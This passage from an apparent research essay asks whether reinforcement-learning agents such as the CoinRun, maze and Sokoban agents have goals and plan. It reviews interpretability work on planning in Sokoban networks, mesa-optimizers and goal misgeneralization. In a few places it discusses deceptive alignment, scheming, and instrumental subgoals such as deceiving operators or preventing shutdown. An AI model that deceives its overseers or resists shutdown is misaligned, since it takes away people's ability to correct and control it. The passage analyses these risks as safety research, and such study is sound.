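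That works for frogs in their usual ponds, but the CoinRun agent failed because it was put in a situation that was unlikely in training. Goal reductionism could be right about what a goal is without helping much to predict which behaviour will carry over. Belrose and Pope say their view makes an AI's goals easy to predict from its training data, but they also list as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun, the training data showed the agent both going right and getting coins, and the difficulty was predicting which behaviour would carry over.

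Turner reaches a similar position by a different argument. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than installing an objective in the agent. These computations then influence behaviour in situations that resemble the ones where training strengthened them. He still calls such influences goals or motivations, so he objects to the idea of a single objective. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he calls the arguments for deceptive alignment "flimsy". A deceptively aligned network only pretends to share its trainers' objective.

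The best reply to both is that an agent can cause harm without having a neatly separate goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes clean goal-directedness, where a goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, from messy goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. Belrose and Pope quote his passage about goal slots, but there he is describing how other people talk, and he doubts that humans are built that way. People grab a biscuit as they pass the jar without having decided to, and follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without working out when honesty benefits them. People like this can still seize power, so Carlsmith concludes that messiness is quite compatible with the usual worries about AI.

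But humans can also work out how to do a task they have never done before, often on the first try. Carlsmith places systems on a spectrum by how well their apparent pursuit of a goal survives a change of circumstances. He calls the brittle end "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. The CoinRun agent seems to be near that end, because its apparent pursuit of the end wall failed as soon as it could pass through the wall. The maze agent is further from it, since it reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen. The human example shows that a messy agent can be dangerous, but not that these agents have the flexibility that makes messy humans dangerous.

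### Networks that do plan

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Two groups have studied the internals of networks that learned to play Sokoban through model-free training, which gives the agent no model of the game or search procedure. The networks share a design called DRC, which has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move and carry their activations over to the next move.

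*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) sets out three conditions for planning. The agent has to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues first tested whether the network's activations could be used to predict the agent's future moves. For every square, one linear probe was trained to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and another to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the picture of the level, so the network had computed something about its future moves that can't be read from one square of the picture. Drawn on the board, the predictions mostly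 formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples the network first formed a route that couldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

To test whether the routes affected behaviour, they edited them. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the direction that the probe associates with an answer $k$, such as "down" or "never", the edit is

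$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They wrote "never" on squares of the short route and a direction on the first square of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested each kind of edit on 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
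|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions are a noisy comparison. Their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of more than 30 points, so some of them must have worked quite often. The third-layer results are still hard to dismiss. The edit also gave the network only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to complete the rest.

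Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't needed because single channels in their network stood for a direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel meant that a box on that square would later move right. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

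The researchers could also follow how the network builds a route. Some filters place short pieces of route beside boxes and targets. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels, and the extending filters carry these values back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The training boards were 10×10 squares, but the network solved a 40×40 level when the researchers made the extending filters 1.4 times as strong. That is better evidence of a general method than any score on ordinary levels. The researchers studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others trained from different seeds.

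Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with an internal value function. Calling it a mesa-optimizer seems fair, since it builds routes, drops bad ones and acts on the rest. It is less clear that it has an internal value function. The game's reward deducts 0.1 for every step, so a long route is worth less than a short one, but the values in the path channels don't fall with length. The network favors short routes because they join up sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They rightly call the mismatch benign, but it means that the preference for short routes isn't written into any objective the network uses. This is a small confirmation, from a network that does plan, of what Belrose and Pope said about inner objectives.

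### Do the CoinRun and maze agents plan too?

The Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone designing it. They don't show that it does so in every game. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when to expect it. Suppose training has a fixed amount of effort $P$ to spend, and the task comes in $N$ varieties that each need a completely different policy. Training can tune the network for each variety, which divides the effort by $N$, or it can spend $f(x)$ on building a network that does $x$ units of searching for itself whenever it acts. The best choice is

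$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Take $P = 10{,}000$ and suppose building a searcher takes $x^2$. With 10 varieties, the best $x$ is 5, and search supplies about 0.5% of the total. With 100 varieties, the best $x$ is 50, and search supplies 40%. The numbers are invented, and the authors say the model makes many questionable simplifications, but the example suggests looking at the number of varieties.

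CoinRun has many levels, but going right and jumping over obstacles works in nearly all of them, and the agent can see only part of the level. Each Sokoban level needs a different solution, and one careless push can ruin it. So one would expect the Sokoban network to plan, but there is little reason to expect planning from the CoinRun agent.

Whether the maze agent searches for a path is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues use mazes to illustrate why training might favour search, because a general rule for finding a path can be shorter than a list of turns. But they expected networks with memory to be more likely to become optimizers, and the maze agent has no memory. Lacking memory doesn't rule out planning, though, since Bush and colleagues report evidence of it in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrent memory.

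In a maze without loops, an agent could also find its way without comparing routes. It could treat every dead end as a wall, then do the same with the new dead ends this creates, until only the path to the target is left. Convolutional layers are well suited to local steps like these. An agent that worked this way would navigate well but wouldn't obviously meet the condition that it evaluates plans.

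Researchers could apply the Sokoban methods to the maze network. They would train probes to predict the agent's later moves at each square, check that these outperform probes trained on the input image, and then edit the predicted route. The last step requires new mazes with loops, so that there is a second route to steer the agent onto. For the CoinRun agent, the same test would reveal little unless the levels were redesigned so that going right sometimes fails.

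The Sokoban networks also planned towards what their designers had rewarded. Neither group trained them with a misleading correlation, such as targets that always lie on one side of the board. Training a network that way and then moving the targets would show whether it can plan a competent route to the wrong place. So far, the evidence for planning and the evidence for wrong goals come from different agents. Bush and colleagues also say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

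### New means and subgoals

An optimizer should find another route as soon as its first one is blocked. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can work out new actions when it meets a new situation, whereas training can only correct a fixed set of heuristics afterwards. Bush and colleagues show Sokoban levels in which walls appear or disappear during play and the agent changes its planned route in response. This is the right kind of evidence, though it consists of examples rather than counts.

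Nothing comparable exists for the agents that misgeneralized, and the closest result counts against the idea that they can switch means. The keys-and-chests agent sometimes kept pursuing the keys in the inventory display, which an agent able to switch means would have given up on.

An instrumental subgoal is something worth having because it helps achieve another goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems competently pursuing a misaligned goal may seek power or deceive their operators as a means to it, and that an advanced system might prevent people from shutting it down. The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system is still running and has more resources. None of the games has an operator or an off switch, so the agents could hardly show such behaviour.

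A simpler sign of having a goal is ignoring a means when it doesn't serve that goal, and these agents didn't show it. The keys-and-chests agent went on collecting keys it couldn't use, and the Heist agent fetched a key with no lock in sight. Both had learned to approach keys without learning that keys are for opening things.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Each step slightly reduces its reward, so the pacing is useful only for what comes later. But the network learned to pace because training encouraged it, and there is no sign that it worked out for itself that more time to compute would help.

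Carlsmith says that arguments about instrumental subgoals depend on a stronger sense of "goal" than many people mean by the word. His example is AlphaStar, a system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts well during a match, so one can reasonably say that it tries to win, but saying that it plays well as part of a long-term strategy for gaining power would require much more. The CoinRun agent is even further from that standard. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defends the worry about schemers but agrees that scheming is "way beyond" such policies.

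### Does more skill make the failure worse?

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, but CoinRun can't test this. The agent scores nothing whether it dies on a saw or runs past the coin, so the two failures are equally bad when measured by reward.

Two of the cases that Shah and colleagues collected come closer, because skill made the outcome worse. One agent cut down all its trees, and the other followed a misleading partner. But neither case needs a goal in any strong sense to explain it. An agent that always chops the nearest tree will eventually chop the last one, and sooner if it is good at chopping. So even on the feature account, there is reason to worry about skilled agents in unfamiliar surroundings.

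Carlsmith questions whether skill can serve any goal equally. Suppose two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages for charity. The advocate will probably do the job less well, because compassion affects what he notices and how hard he pushes. In a messy agent, skills and motives may be similarly entangled, so the agent may not be able to use everything it has learned for a new goal. The maze agent behaves a little like this. It navigates expertly to the top right, but it often failed to reach a square that researchers had marked far from that path.

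An agent with a goal in the strong sense would persist against obstacles that training never included, such as people trying to stop it. An agent made of learned responses can do a great deal of damage, but an unfamiliar kind of barrier should often stop it, while a planner with the same skills should look for a way around. Researchers could test this difference even in small games by training maze agents to several levels of skill, blocking the usual route to the old corner with an object the agents have never seen, leaving a longer route open, and counting how many agents take it.
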